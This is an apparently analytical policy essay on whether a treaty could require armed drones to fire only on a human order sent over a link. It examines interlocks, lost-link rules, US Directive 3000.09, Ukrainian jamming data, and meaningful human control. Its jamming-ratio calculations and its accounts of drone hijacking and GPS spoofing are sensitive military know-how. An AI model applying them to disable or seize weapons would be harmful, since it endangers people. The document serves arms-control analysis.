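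After giving the order, the operator needs a way to call off the attack. Suppose the link has a total delay of 1.5 seconds and she takes one second to react. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 750 metres in that time, so if a civilian appears during the last 750 metres of its flight, she can't divert it in time. She also needs somewhere else to send the missile. Crews who guide missiles with a laser can choose an empty spot beforehand and move the laser there if a civilian appears. A small loitering munition, a drone that circles and then dives into its target, may be able to pull out of the dive, and AeroVironment advertises this feature for its Switchblade. A bullet can't be diverted, so the operator of a gun can't call off a shot after firing it.

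### The firing interlock

A drone could have all of these features and still fire without an order, unless a firing interlock prevented it. A simple way to check for an interlock is to disconnect the antenna and see whether the drone can still fire at a test target. If it can, the link may be useful to the operator, but it doesn't ensure that a human makes the decision to fire.

Weapons that wait for a person's approval are common. The ICRC describes sentry guns at borders that automatically pick out people but need human authorisation to shoot. It also cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's count of 154 weapons with some autonomy in targeting. Fifty of these recognised targets automatically but left a person to approve or begin the attack, and 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The count reflects how armies operate these weapons and doesn't measure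 how hard it would be to make the 50 fire without approval.

The cheapest interlock to build is a few lines of code in the weapon's main program. It can check everything discussed so far, including the signature, the age of the picture and the identity of the target. The maker can correct mistakes with an update, but an update can also remove the interlock.

Mistakes are a danger even when nobody means to cheat. A well-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine. Earlier models had separate circuits that cut off the beam when the settings were unsafe, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported in 1993 that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software errors, but there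 it only blew fuses because the hardware stopped the beam.

Weapon designers already use separate hardware to prevent accidents. The American safety standard for fuzes requires at least two independent safety features, so that a shell cannot explode in a soldier's hands. One might respond to the shock of launch and another to the distance flown. An interlock for a loitering munition could add a valid human order to those conditions. Without that order, the warhead would stay unarmed, and a drone that dived at a truck would hit it but not explode.

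The World Economic Forum article proposed keeping the onboard processors unconnected to the firing circuit. Something still has to check the signature on an order, and in practice that would be a small second processor between the radio and the firing circuit. A hardware interlock therefore also contains software. Its advantage is that this software can be short enough for engineers to examine every line, and that reprogramming the main computer cannot change it.

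MAVLink's signing uses the same secret key at both ends, so any computer that can check an order can also sign one. If the drone's main computer held that key, new software could compose an attack order, sign it and pass it to the interlock. Public-key cryptography avoids this because the console signs orders with a private key, while the interlock holds only a public key that can check signatures. Taking the drone apart would not reveal the private key. The owner could still copy the private key into the drone, or connect the console to a program in place of a person, and the interlock would not detect either change.

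Unlike a software interlock, a simple interlock in separate hardware can confirm that an order has come but not that the weapon is flying at the right target. Once the warhead is armed, the main computer still steers the weapon and could turn it towards something else. Designers can limit this risk by making the order expire. If a drone flies at 30 metres a second and its warhead disarms ten seconds after the order arrives, it can hit only something within 300 metres of where it was at that moment. It is probably best to use both kinds of interlock, with the software checking which target the operator chose and the hardware checking that she gave an order.

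### When the link fails

Links can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a hill, heavy rain or a broken connector, as well as through jamming. Every uncrewed weapon therefore needs a programmed response to losing its link. The ICRC notes that civilian industry standards for factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars similarly require that a person can deactivate the machine or that it has a fail-safe.

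The safest response to a lost link begins with holding fire, but an airborne drone also has to go somewhere. Large drones usually fly to a preset point, circle while they try to reconnect, and then return to base, but this does not always work. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper over Afghanistan, and an Air Force fighter shot it down before it could leave the country. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unarmed US Navy helicopter drone, lost contact during a test in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back as programmed, and it flew 23 miles, entering restricted airspace around Washington, before its operators regained control. The interlock must therefore keep the weapon safe even if the drone's navigation goes wrong.

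A drone that cannot get home can land, but the enemy may then capture a working weapon. A drone built for a single flight may have no way to land safely, so it would have to neutralise itself. Permanently disarming the warhead is better than blowing it up, since a drone that explodes whenever it loses contact may explode over a village. An authorising rule would permit all of these responses, because the weapon does not attack anything in any of them.

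It is harder to judge whether a weapon that loses its link should continue to a target that a person has already chosen. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target on their own if the connection failed, although operators piloted them until the final dive. A ban of the kind discussed here would probably allow this, because a person chose the target.

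But the permission should depend on when contact failed, because an operator who has chosen a target has not necessarily decided to attack it. If the operator had marked the truck but was still waiting to see who got out when the link failed, the drone should hold fire. If she had ordered the attack and the missile was on its way, it could continue, though she would no longer be able to stop it. Armies already accept this with fire-and-forget missiles. Fifteen seconds without contact is similar to such a missile's flight time, but a loitering munition that stayed aloft for half an hour could strike long after her reasons for the order had disappeared. A treaty could limit how long a weapon may continue an attack without contact.

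An authorising rule would forbid a weapon from searching for a new target after losing contact. Weapons that can do this already exist. Just Security describes the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, and the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says can operate where jamming prevents radio control. The V2U can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

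The dispute is mostly about what counts as new. Suppose the operator has ordered an attack on a tank, contact fails, and the tank drives into smoke. At 30 kilometres an hour, after 20 seconds out of sight, the tank could be anywhere within 167 metres of where it was last seen, an area of about 9 hectares. If the drone finds one tank there, it is probably the right one. In Just Security's example of the scattered formation, nobody has seen the tanks for 20 minutes. At the same speed, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, and a drone searching those 300-plus square kilometres would be looking for any tank that fitted the description.

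Some existing weapons fall between these cases. The Department of Defense classes some missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous. Their users rely on tactics to make it likely that the chosen targets are the only ones in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The missile searches an area that a person picked because the target was there. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck Russian airfields in June 2025, was similar. Just Security reports that operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but that the drones could identify and rank targets within those groups and adjust their flight after losing the signal. Because the bombers were parked, the search was much easier to limit than a search for moving tanks would be.

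Some people would allow a wider search, and the ICRC's narrower ban might permit one for warships far from civilians. Soldiers may also object that if a weapon always holds fire when it loses its link, the enemy can stop any attack by jamming.

The objection has force, but an exception for lost contact would undo an authorising rule, because an owner who wanted an autonomous weapon could just switch off the radio. A workable rule might let the drone continue while its sensors kept sight of the chosen object, and for a few seconds if smoke or trees blocked the view. In five seconds the tank could have moved at most 42 metres. Some attacks on legitimate targets would fail under this rule.

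### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive restricted what a semi-autonomous weapon could do "in the event of degraded or lost communications", so designers had to make the restriction take effect even when the link was only degraded. The weapon could continue to a target its operator had already selected, but could not search for a new one.

The 2023 text drops the rule. It still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, but a statement of intent is weaker than a duty to design the weapon so that it cannot engage any others. The definition of target selection is also looser. In 2012 it meant determining that a target "is to be engaged", as Gubrud and Altmann quote it, which sounds like a decision to attack. The Department of Defense now defines it as identifying a target "for engagement",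 which an operator could arguably do before deciding whether to attack.

Other parts of the 2023 directive also restrict, but do not prohibit, drones intended to choose targets by themselves after losing contact. Such a drone would have an autonomous mode, and most weapons with such a mode need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

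Both versions also deal with attacks that go beyond what the commander intended. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that could not finish an attack within the intended time had to stop or "seek" further input from its operator. The 2023 version adds limits on area and other conditions, and the weapon must now "obtain" the input before it continues. This is stricter, since a jammed drone can seek input without getting it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) treats the 2012 provision as direct human control, in contrast to the directive's general emphasis on control through design and testing. But the requirement applies only when an attack exceeds its limits, so a drone that loses contact does not need operator input under this rule if it stays within the planned time and area.

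As Human Rights Watch noted, the glossary lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. It also lists jamming and spoofing. It then says that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". This language suggests the Pentagon does not want to accept as many missed attacks as a compulsory hold-fire rule would cause.

The text may soon change again. In mid-August 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the renamed Department of War's official list of directives, still dated 3000.09 to 25 January 2023. The White House's 90-day deadline for an update passed in September, apparently without a published replacement. Recent doctrine gives little reason to expect the lost-communications rule to return. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, described new targeting guidance with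 a warning that faster warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### The link as a point of attack

A compulsory link gives an enemy something to listen to, imitate or block. Outsiders have repeatedly intercepted drone video. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009 that militants in Iraq had recorded video from Predator drones with SkyGrabber, a program that cost about $26. The video was unencrypted, partly because encryption would have made it harder to share with troops on the ground. American officials said that nobody had taken control of a drone. Hezbollah claimed in 2010 that it had used intercepted Israeli drone video to prepare its 1997 ambush of Israeli commandos at Ansariya, in Lebanon. In 2016 The Intercept published documents showing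 that British and American intelligence had watched Israeli drone video from Cyprus.

Encryption prevents this kind of eavesdropping, but it does not replace signing orders. A drone that encrypts its video but accepts unsigned commands might still be controlled by a stranger. In 2013 the American programmer Samy Kamkar built a drone that could find certain Parrot toy drones in flight, disconnect their owners and take control, because the toys did not check who was sending the commands. The Israeli company D-Fend now sells equipment that takes over commercial drones and lands them.

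There is much less public evidence that anyone has seized a military drone through its command link. Iran captured a nearly intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 and said its electronic warfare unit had brought it down. American officials blamed a malfunction. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that his side had jammed the link and then fed the drone false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while its computer placed it at its home base. Outside experts disagreed about whether this was feasible. But in 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues from the University of Texas used false GPS signals to make a small helicopter drone descend at White Sands, New Mexico, until a safety pilot took over.

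If the Iranian account is true, the attack exploited the drone's lost-link behaviour: jamming made it head for home, and false signals changed where home seemed to be. Signed commands would not have helped. This is another reason to disarm an armed drone's warhead before it flies home, whatever position its navigation system shows.

Removing the link would prevent an enemy from hijacking a weapon by radio, but the enemy could still deceive it through its sensors. The ICRC warns that image-recognition software is vulnerable to such tricks. Without a link, the operator would not notice the deception and could not stop the attack. An interlock that fails safe limits what an enemy can achieve by jamming, because the weapon does nothing when it loses the link. The serious danger is a stolen signing key. If a whole fleet shared one key, a single theft could give an enemy control of thousands of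 armed drones, so each weapon would need its own key and the army would need a quick way to cancel it.

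## Can a link be kept working in war, and what does requiring one cost?

If a weapon does nothing without an order, jamming its radio is an easy defence, because it requires neither a stolen key nor skill at breaking codes. The military disadvantage of requiring a link therefore depends largely on how often links fail in battle. Russia's war against Ukraine has produced far more evidence about that than was available when Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013.

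### Why armed forces want weapons that work without a link

Jamming is the best-known problem with requiring a link. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016), which argues for a ban, adds that an enemy may capture the link, that its transmissions may reveal where the weapon is, and that there is always some delay between an order and its execution. Transmissions can also reveal where the operator is, and an army that locates her antenna can shell it. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian jammer maker Kvertus, wrote in *Why electronic warfare support systems take off in 2026* (Novyny.LIVE, January 2026) that electronic sensors can detect drones tens of kilometres away, but that defenders will need other sensors once drones stop using a control link. He sells electronic sensors, so the ranges he gives may be too high.

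Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) point out in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a lost link usually ends a remote-controlled mission. Soldiers who were counting on that mission may then be in danger. A weapon that doesn't need a link can also go where signals don't reach. Blanchard adds in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that such weapons could make up for shortages of soldiers at the front.

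Those shortages are hard to measure. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said in 2026 that Russia had raised the number of people working with drones from about 86,000 to more than 114,000 in four months, according to *Не на оптоволокні*, a report by the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24. But in the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), a Ukrainian drone operator said that a Russian drive to recruit students had reached only 16 per cent of its target after four months. The two claims seem to conflict, and both come from Russia's opponents.

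A link rule would not require a full-time pilot for every weapon, because a person is needed only when there is a target to judge. On 13 and 14 May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent, Russia launched 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine. Suppose each had needed an operator for five minutes at the end of its flight. If they had arrived evenly over 24 hours, five or six operators could have handled them. If they had all arrived within the same ten minutes, the attack would have needed nearly 800. The rule would therefore require the most operators for massed attacks, which armies hope to carry out with swarms.

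### How jamming works

A jammer succeeds when its noise reaches the drone's receiver with enough power to bury the operator's signal. In free space, the power that arrives from any transmitter falls with the square of the distance. If the drone's own antenna receives equally well from all directions, the ratio of jamming to signal is

J/S = (P_J × G_J) / (P_S × G_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

Here P is the power of each transmitter, G is how strongly its antenna concentrates that power towards the drone, and d is its distance from the drone. J marks the jammer and S the operator's signal. If P and G are the same for both, and the jammer is 1 kilometre from the drone while the operator is 10 kilometres away, the ratio is 10², so the jammer's noise reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the operator's signal. This is a difference of 20 decibels, because every 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten.

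The geometry favours the defender, who can put the jammer beside the target and wait for the drone to come closer. When the drone is 250 metres away, the ratio in the same example is 1,600. But the video travels the other way, to the operator's receiver, and the jammer is about 11 kilometres from it, slightly further than the drone. If the drone and the jammer transmit at equal power, the video arrives a little stronger than the jamming. The operator might see the target quite well but be unable to order the attack. To block the video too, the enemy would need a stronger jammer or one nearer the operator.

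Orders are easier to protect from jamming than video because they contain much less data. Some radios hop between channels in a sequence shared only by the transmitter and receiver. If there are 100 channels and the jammer can't follow the hops, it has to divide its power among all of them, which cancels a hundredfold power advantage. Other radios spread each message across a wide band and recombine it at the receiver. The gain against jamming is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate. Orders sent at 10 kilobits a second across 10 megahertz gain a factor of about 1,000, which is ten times what is needed to overcome the jammer in the example. Compressed video sent at 3 megabits a second across the same band gains a factor of only about three.

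A directional antenna helps because the operator is usually behind the drone and the jammer in front of it. An antenna that receives 100 times better from behind than from in front removes the jammer's advantage, but it adds weight and has to stay pointed the right way while the drone turns. A relay drone helps by shortening the distance the signal travels to the attacking drone. A relay 2 kilometres away cuts the jammer's advantage from 100 times to 4, and it can send signals over hills that would block a signal from the ground, but the enemy can shoot at it. Raising the operator's transmitting power a hundredfold would also work, but it would make the operator much easier to find.

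These measures make jamming harder but not impossible, since the enemy can respond with more power or more jammers. How often links survive jamming in practice is an empirical question.

### Losses to jamming in Ukraine

Jajcay (2025) gives the most direct count of drones lost to jamming and interference in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, which describes his six months on a small Ukrainian team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. The team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. By his records, 43 per cent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. About 3 per cent failed because Ukraine's own jammers came on without warning, and at least another 3 per cent failed because of interference from other drones.

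On these figures, a perfect link would have raised the team's hit rate to roughly 68 per cent, assuming that the 37 sorties in every 100 that failed because of jamming or interference would have done as well as the other 63.

A participant's tally is better evidence than most, but this one covers a single team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, and Jajcay gives percentages without the number of sorties. The figures could be biased in either direction. His commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jamming was almost certain, which raised the losses. The team also turned down missions because of interference, weather or faults, and including those lowers the success rate to 20 to 30 per cent. The drones used cheap, unencrypted analogue radios, and frequency hopping was still rare. The 31 per cent is therefore a result for poor radios under heavy jamming.

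Jajcay also describes delays that the formula leaves out. As many as a dozen drone teams competed for a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for one to become free. A rule requiring a link on every weapon would add to this crowding as armies bought more drones. Ukraine's own jammers could also ground his drones for hours. Russian drones could not fly while Russian jammers were running either, so neither army could leave its jammers on all the time.

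### What terminal guidance adds

Terminal guidance to a target the pilot has picked raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By the study's account, one or two drones can then do the work of eight or nine.

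The CSIS figures rest on agreement among interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies. Some of those companies sell guidance equipment, and the study presents no trial or log of sorties. Its baseline also varies, since operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. Jajcay's 43 per cent fits the higher range. Kirichenko (2025), in an article for the US Army War College, reports a rise from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent, roughly a doubling, whereas CSIS reports a three- or fourfold gain. Both gains are better read as informed estimates than as measurements.

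Resistance to jamming accounts for only part of the gain from terminal guidance, which also compensates for clumsy pilots, for the signal fading near the ground, and for a control delay that CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A better radio alone would not solve all of these problems.

Both kinds of drone compared in these figures attack targets that a person has chosen, so the figures don't measure how much better a drone would do if it searched for its own targets. A link rule would probably let a weapon finish an attack that a person had already ordered, in which case an army could keep most of the gain in these figures.

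The size of the jammed area matters because it determines how long a drone must fly without a link. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers that distance in about ten seconds. Recognition software can now lock on from an average of 1 kilometre in combat, so the operator can choose the target and order the attack while the drone is still outside the jammed area. A rule requiring contact until impact would remove this advantage.

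Large jammers are a harder problem. CSIS reports a strip of them 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"* summarises earlier research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, which found about one major Russian system for every 10 kilometres of front. A drone can cross a jammed area without choosing its own targets. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the area and the pilot regains contact. Other drones navigate by comparing camera views with stored satellite images, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* explains.

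Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone flies parts of its route by itself, but an operator told CSIS that he flew the last stretch to a target more than 1,250 kilometres away largely by hand. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the link keeps working at that distance. His account is evidence that links don't always fail deep in enemy territory, but it doesn't show how often they do. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a much-quoted RUSI figure for long-range attacks, but that figure doesn't separate any drones that lost contact from those that Russian air defences shot down.

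### Fibre-optic drones

A cable avoids radio jamming altogether. As it flies, the drone unwinds an optical fibre thinner than fishing line, which carries pictures and orders. Russia first used these drones in large numbers in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region who depended on a single supply road. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones have a range of over 30 kilometres and that one Ukrainian model reaches about 40. Ukraine took up the technology in earnest in 2025 and within months had approved more than 80 designs of its own.

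It is less clear how far cable has replaced radio. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reported in September that fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of those the National Guard used, up from about a fifth. In May, the Kyiv Independent had described Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia. Both could be right if the Guard is unusual or the share rose over the summer, but the Guard's figure can't be applied to all of Ukraine's forces. An officer of Ukraine's Azov brigade told Channel 24 that he still met Russian radio-controlled drones more often than fibre-optic ones on his part of the front. He also said fibre-optic drones are harder to count, since his troops mostly discover them after destroying them or by the cable they leave behind.

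Fibre-optic drones still have drawbacks. Jajcay, who had not flown them himself, says the cable can snag, and the drone can't circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. The Azov officer says they also fly lower and slower, so mobile gun teams destroy many before they arrive. But a fibre-optic drone can land beside a road and wait for hours, because it has no radio transmitter to drain its battery.

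The price of fibre has also jumped from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, partly because of demand from data centres, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The cable for a 30-kilometre flight can now cost almost $1,000. The Kyiv Independent reports a similar increase for a 50-kilometre spool, from around $300 to $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350.

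Ukraine plans to build at least 3 million FPV drones in 2026 and Russia 3.5 million, according to UA.News. Fitting each with 20 kilometres of fibre would take 130 million kilometres and cost about $3.9 billion at $30 a kilometre. That is more than the drones themselves would cost at $350 each. The quantity seems plausible, since analysts at the Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities expect drones to use up to 146 million kilometres of fibre this year.

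A rough comparison of cost per hit shows why armies like terminal guidance. The table uses Jajcay's figure of $500 per sortie for a radio-controlled drone and his estimate that 10 kilometres of cable doubles the drone's price. The module's Ukrainian maker, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that the guidance module costs $50 to $100.

| Drone | Cost per sortie | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
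| Radio, typical pilot (CSIS) | $500 | 15% | $3,300 |
| Radio, Jajcay's team | $500 | 43% | $1,160 |
| Radio with terminal guidance | $600 | 75% | $800 |
| Fibre, if it prevents every link failure | $1,000 | 68% | $1,470 |

The hit rates come from different people counting in different ways, and the last one is hypothetical, so small differences mean little. Even if a fibre-optic drone never missed, it would cost more per hit than a guided one at these prices, so an army trying to save money will add a $100 computer before it adds a cable.

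### Satellites and relays

Some Ukrainian manufacturers are responding to the price of cable by fitting Starlink satellite terminals, which UA.News prices at about $300. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink is "almost impossible to jam". This is probably mainly because the terminal receives signals from above in a narrow beam, and noise from a jammer on the ground mostly arrives from outside that beam.

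A link that resists jamming can still fail. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported Starlink disruptions in late October, five months after Lee's remark. A drone waiting for an order is equally useless whether an enemy, a software fault or a company's decision has interrupted the service. Russian forces had by then lost nearly all their access to Starlink, and Lee said they had nothing comparable.

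Drones with better conventional radios have also had some success against jamming. CSIS describes a 2024 demonstration in Ukraine in which Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance drone flew while seven powerful jammers operated at once. In a second phase, the drone flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and sent back the coordinates of an air defence battery, which Ukraine then struck with rockets. The V-BAT had both frequency-hopping radios and software for navigating without GPS, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the radios contributed. CSIS's account comes from conversations with the manufacturer. The V-BAT also costs far more than a drone that an army expects to lose on its first flight.

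### Has jamming pushed states towards autonomy?

Sparrow expected the weakness of satellite links to lead to weapons that could operate without them, and doubted military spokesmen who promised that autonomous robots would never be allowed to kill. He also argued that in some kinds of combat computers would eventually decide faster and more accurately than people, and that countries at war would then have to field autonomous weapons or accept "a severe military disadvantage".

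He was right about the pressure. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) dates Russia's and Ukraine's growing interest in drones with machine vision to at least mid-2023. Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with such features in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it built. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, though Ukraine had published no target.

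Companies see terminal guidance as a step towards greater autonomy. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it planned to add automatic target recognition, navigation without GPS and automated take-off, so that a pilot would only have to launch the drone and give it a point on the map. The drone would then fly, attack and return in radio silence. A link rule would have to stop this development before its last stages, even though most of the parts would already be in mass production.

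So far, most of the effort has gone into keeping the operator in contact, using cables, relays, satellite terminals and frequency-hopping radios. Russia has even added links to some of its long-range Shahed drones, which had mostly flown to fixed coordinates without them. Filimonov reports that in the second half of 2025 some Shaheds appeared with cameras and radio modems that passed signals along a chain of drones to an operator. With a person watching, they could hit moving trains.

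Reports differ on how autonomous the weapons used in Ukraine have become. CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in March 2025 and attributed this to immature technology. Filimonov wrote that drones that hunt without an operator were being tested but had not reached mass production by the end of that year. By July 2026, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reported autonomous drones "pummeling Russian supply lines", with the Hornet as its example. The Kyiv Independent describes the same drone as capable of "semi-autonomously" engaging targets. The Hornet costs around $5,000, has a range of up to 200 kilometres and has hunted trucks as far as 160 kilometres behind the front. Neither description makes clear whether a person picks each truck, which anyone applying a treaty would need to know. Just Security's account of the Russian V2U suggests that at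 least one weapon in the war can already select its own targets.

The speed argument is weaker against ground targets. Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes from request to strike in the best conditions, so a few seconds of human thought hardly mattered. The argument is much stronger against incoming missiles and drones, which The Fourth Law plans to intercept with sentry drones that would launch themselves.

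Sparrow's prediction therefore looks early rather than wrong. Weak links push armies towards autonomy when the software can do the operator's job and costs less than protecting the link. That was rarely true in 2024, but it may be true by now for trucks on an open road.

### Under water

Most of the remedies do not work under water. Seawater absorbs drones' radio signals within a few centimetres. Navies reach submerged submarines with very low radio frequencies, but these need enormous transmitters on shore, penetrate only tens of metres, and carry very little data in one direction. An operator might use them to order an attack, but the weapon could not send back a picture.

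Sound travels much further through water than radio does, but only at about 1,500 metres a second. A message takes nearly 7 seconds to cover 10 kilometres, so a question and its answer take about 13. The low data rate is a worse limitation. Over that distance an acoustic modem might send 2 kilobits a second, less than a thousandth of what compressed video needs. A single sonar image of 50 kilobytes would take over three minutes to send.

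If an armed underwater vehicle had to send two such images in the exchange of confirmations that Gubrud and Altmann suggest, the exchange would take about seven minutes. In that time, a ship travelling at 15 knots would move more than three kilometres. The vehicle could instead send one short message with the ship's position, speed and probable type, but the operator would then be approving the machine's judgement without seeing the evidence, which Gubrud and Altmann's rules forbid. Anyone with a hydrophone could also hear the exchange, a serious drawback for a weapon that relies on being quiet to survive.

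Cable works under water too, and navies have used it for decades. Many heavy torpedoes trail a wire or an optical fibre back to the submarine that fired them, some for tens of kilometres, so an operator can steer them and change the target. A link rule would suit these weapons fairly well, as long as they did not start searching for targets on their own after the wire broke.

An untethered vehicle could surface, raise an antenna and request permission to attack by satellite. This might be acceptable for an attack on a ship in harbour. It would make little sense for a vehicle hunting a submarine, which could lose track of its target on the way up and would reveal its own position. The rule would also exclude weapons that wait for a target to approach, such as the CAPTOR, a torpedo moored in a capsule that listened for submarines and launched itself at them. The US Navy introduced it in 1979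 and has since retired it.

A rule requiring a communication link would come close to banning long-range underwater weapons from attacking while submerged. Sauer counted the sea among the places where autonomy was advancing fastest, because it is less cluttered than land. States with large submarine programmes would notice the restriction immediately.

### Unworkable, or only expensive?

One conclusion is that no army at war would obey the rule. Jammers are cheap and common, and jamming would be a complete defence against a drone that has to hold fire without an order. Jajcay's losses support this view, as does the speed with which both armies adopted terminal guidance. The enemy would also invest more in jamming if it knew that the other side's weapons depended on a link.

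Even so, both armies have kept using enormous numbers of remotely operated weapons under some of the heaviest jamming in history. According to the Kyiv Independent, small drones now cause around 80 per cent of casualties at the front, and people have piloted most of them. The drones Jajcay's team used failed more than half the time, but a drone with that failure rate can still be useful if it costs $500. Other weapons can also carry out many of the attacks that fail. Jajcay could not recall hitting anything beyond the range of mortars, whose shells cost less than $100, though drones now reach much further behind the lines than his did.

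For aircraft, the evidence suggests that the rule is feasible but burdensome if the link has to work only until a person has chosen the target and ordered the attack. An army would have to pay for better radios, relays, cable or satellite service, and give up attacks in which the drone had to look for a target after losing contact. Nobody has published hit rates for drones that search on their own, so the military value of those attacks is a guess, though it will probably grow as the software improves. If the rule required contact until impact, the army would also lose much of the benefit of terminal guidance, and there would be a strong case that the rule is unworkable.

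The short distances in Ukraine also make it easier to keep a link working, because much of the fighting takes place within 30 kilometres of the operator. In a war across an ocean, cable would be too short for most attacks and the satellites carrying the link would be targets.

Even on land, the rule would burden some states more than others. China makes more than half of the world's optical fibre, and access to the best satellite network depends on an American company. A state without reliable access to either would give up more by accepting the rule than a state with both, and would have good reason to demand something in return.

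## Does a working link keep a person in control?

There is strong evidence that a working cable or satellite link does not ensure that a person controls a drone, even if the drone cannot fire without an order. Whether anyone controls a drone without a link is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether a person can exercise control before the drone takes off.

### What counts as meaningful control

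The British group Article 36 has promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), written for a CCW meeting, divides the idea into four parts. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings. A person must judge and act in time, with some chance to intervene later. Somebody must also be accountable for the result. A link helps with the information and the timing. It does not make the software predictable, and it makes a person accountable only if someone records who gave the order.

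Governments ask for "meaningful", "sufficient" or "appropriate" control. In *Convergences in state positions on human control*, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, finds much common ground behind these different terms. However, Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* finds wide agreement that people must remain responsible for lethal force, but little agreement on what this requires of them.

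They base their own answer on three reasons for involving a person: to catch errors before they cause unlawful harm, to have someone accountable for the attack, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They then rank weapons by how much the person does, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the person and the program do | Does the weapon need an order for each attack? |
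|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Yes |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Yes |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person approves it | Yes |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | No |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further involvement | No |

The same signal opens a firing interlock at levels 1, 2 and 3, so a rule that requires only a link does not distinguish between them. Amoroso and Tamburrini, by contrast, would make levels 1 and 2 the default and accept level 3 only for targets that planners had already identified or for places where a person had confirmed that no civilians were present. A treaty that required only an order over the link would let an operator approve a program's choices one after another in a crowded town.

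### Approving a target without judging it

At level 3, the operator might see a truck with a box around it and a label reading "military vehicle, 94%". She may base her approval on her own view of the truck or only on the label, and the link carries the same order either way.

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. It can lead an operator to approve a wrong target because the software suggested it, or to overlook a school because the software did not flag it.

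*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports two experiments that simulated decisions about drone strikes. Participants judged from brief, ambiguous images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, then heard the opinion of a robot that disagreed with them at random. They usually reversed their decision when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

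There is some evidence that military personnel are less prone to automation bias than civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment from May 2025 in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did a target-identification task. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same experiment.

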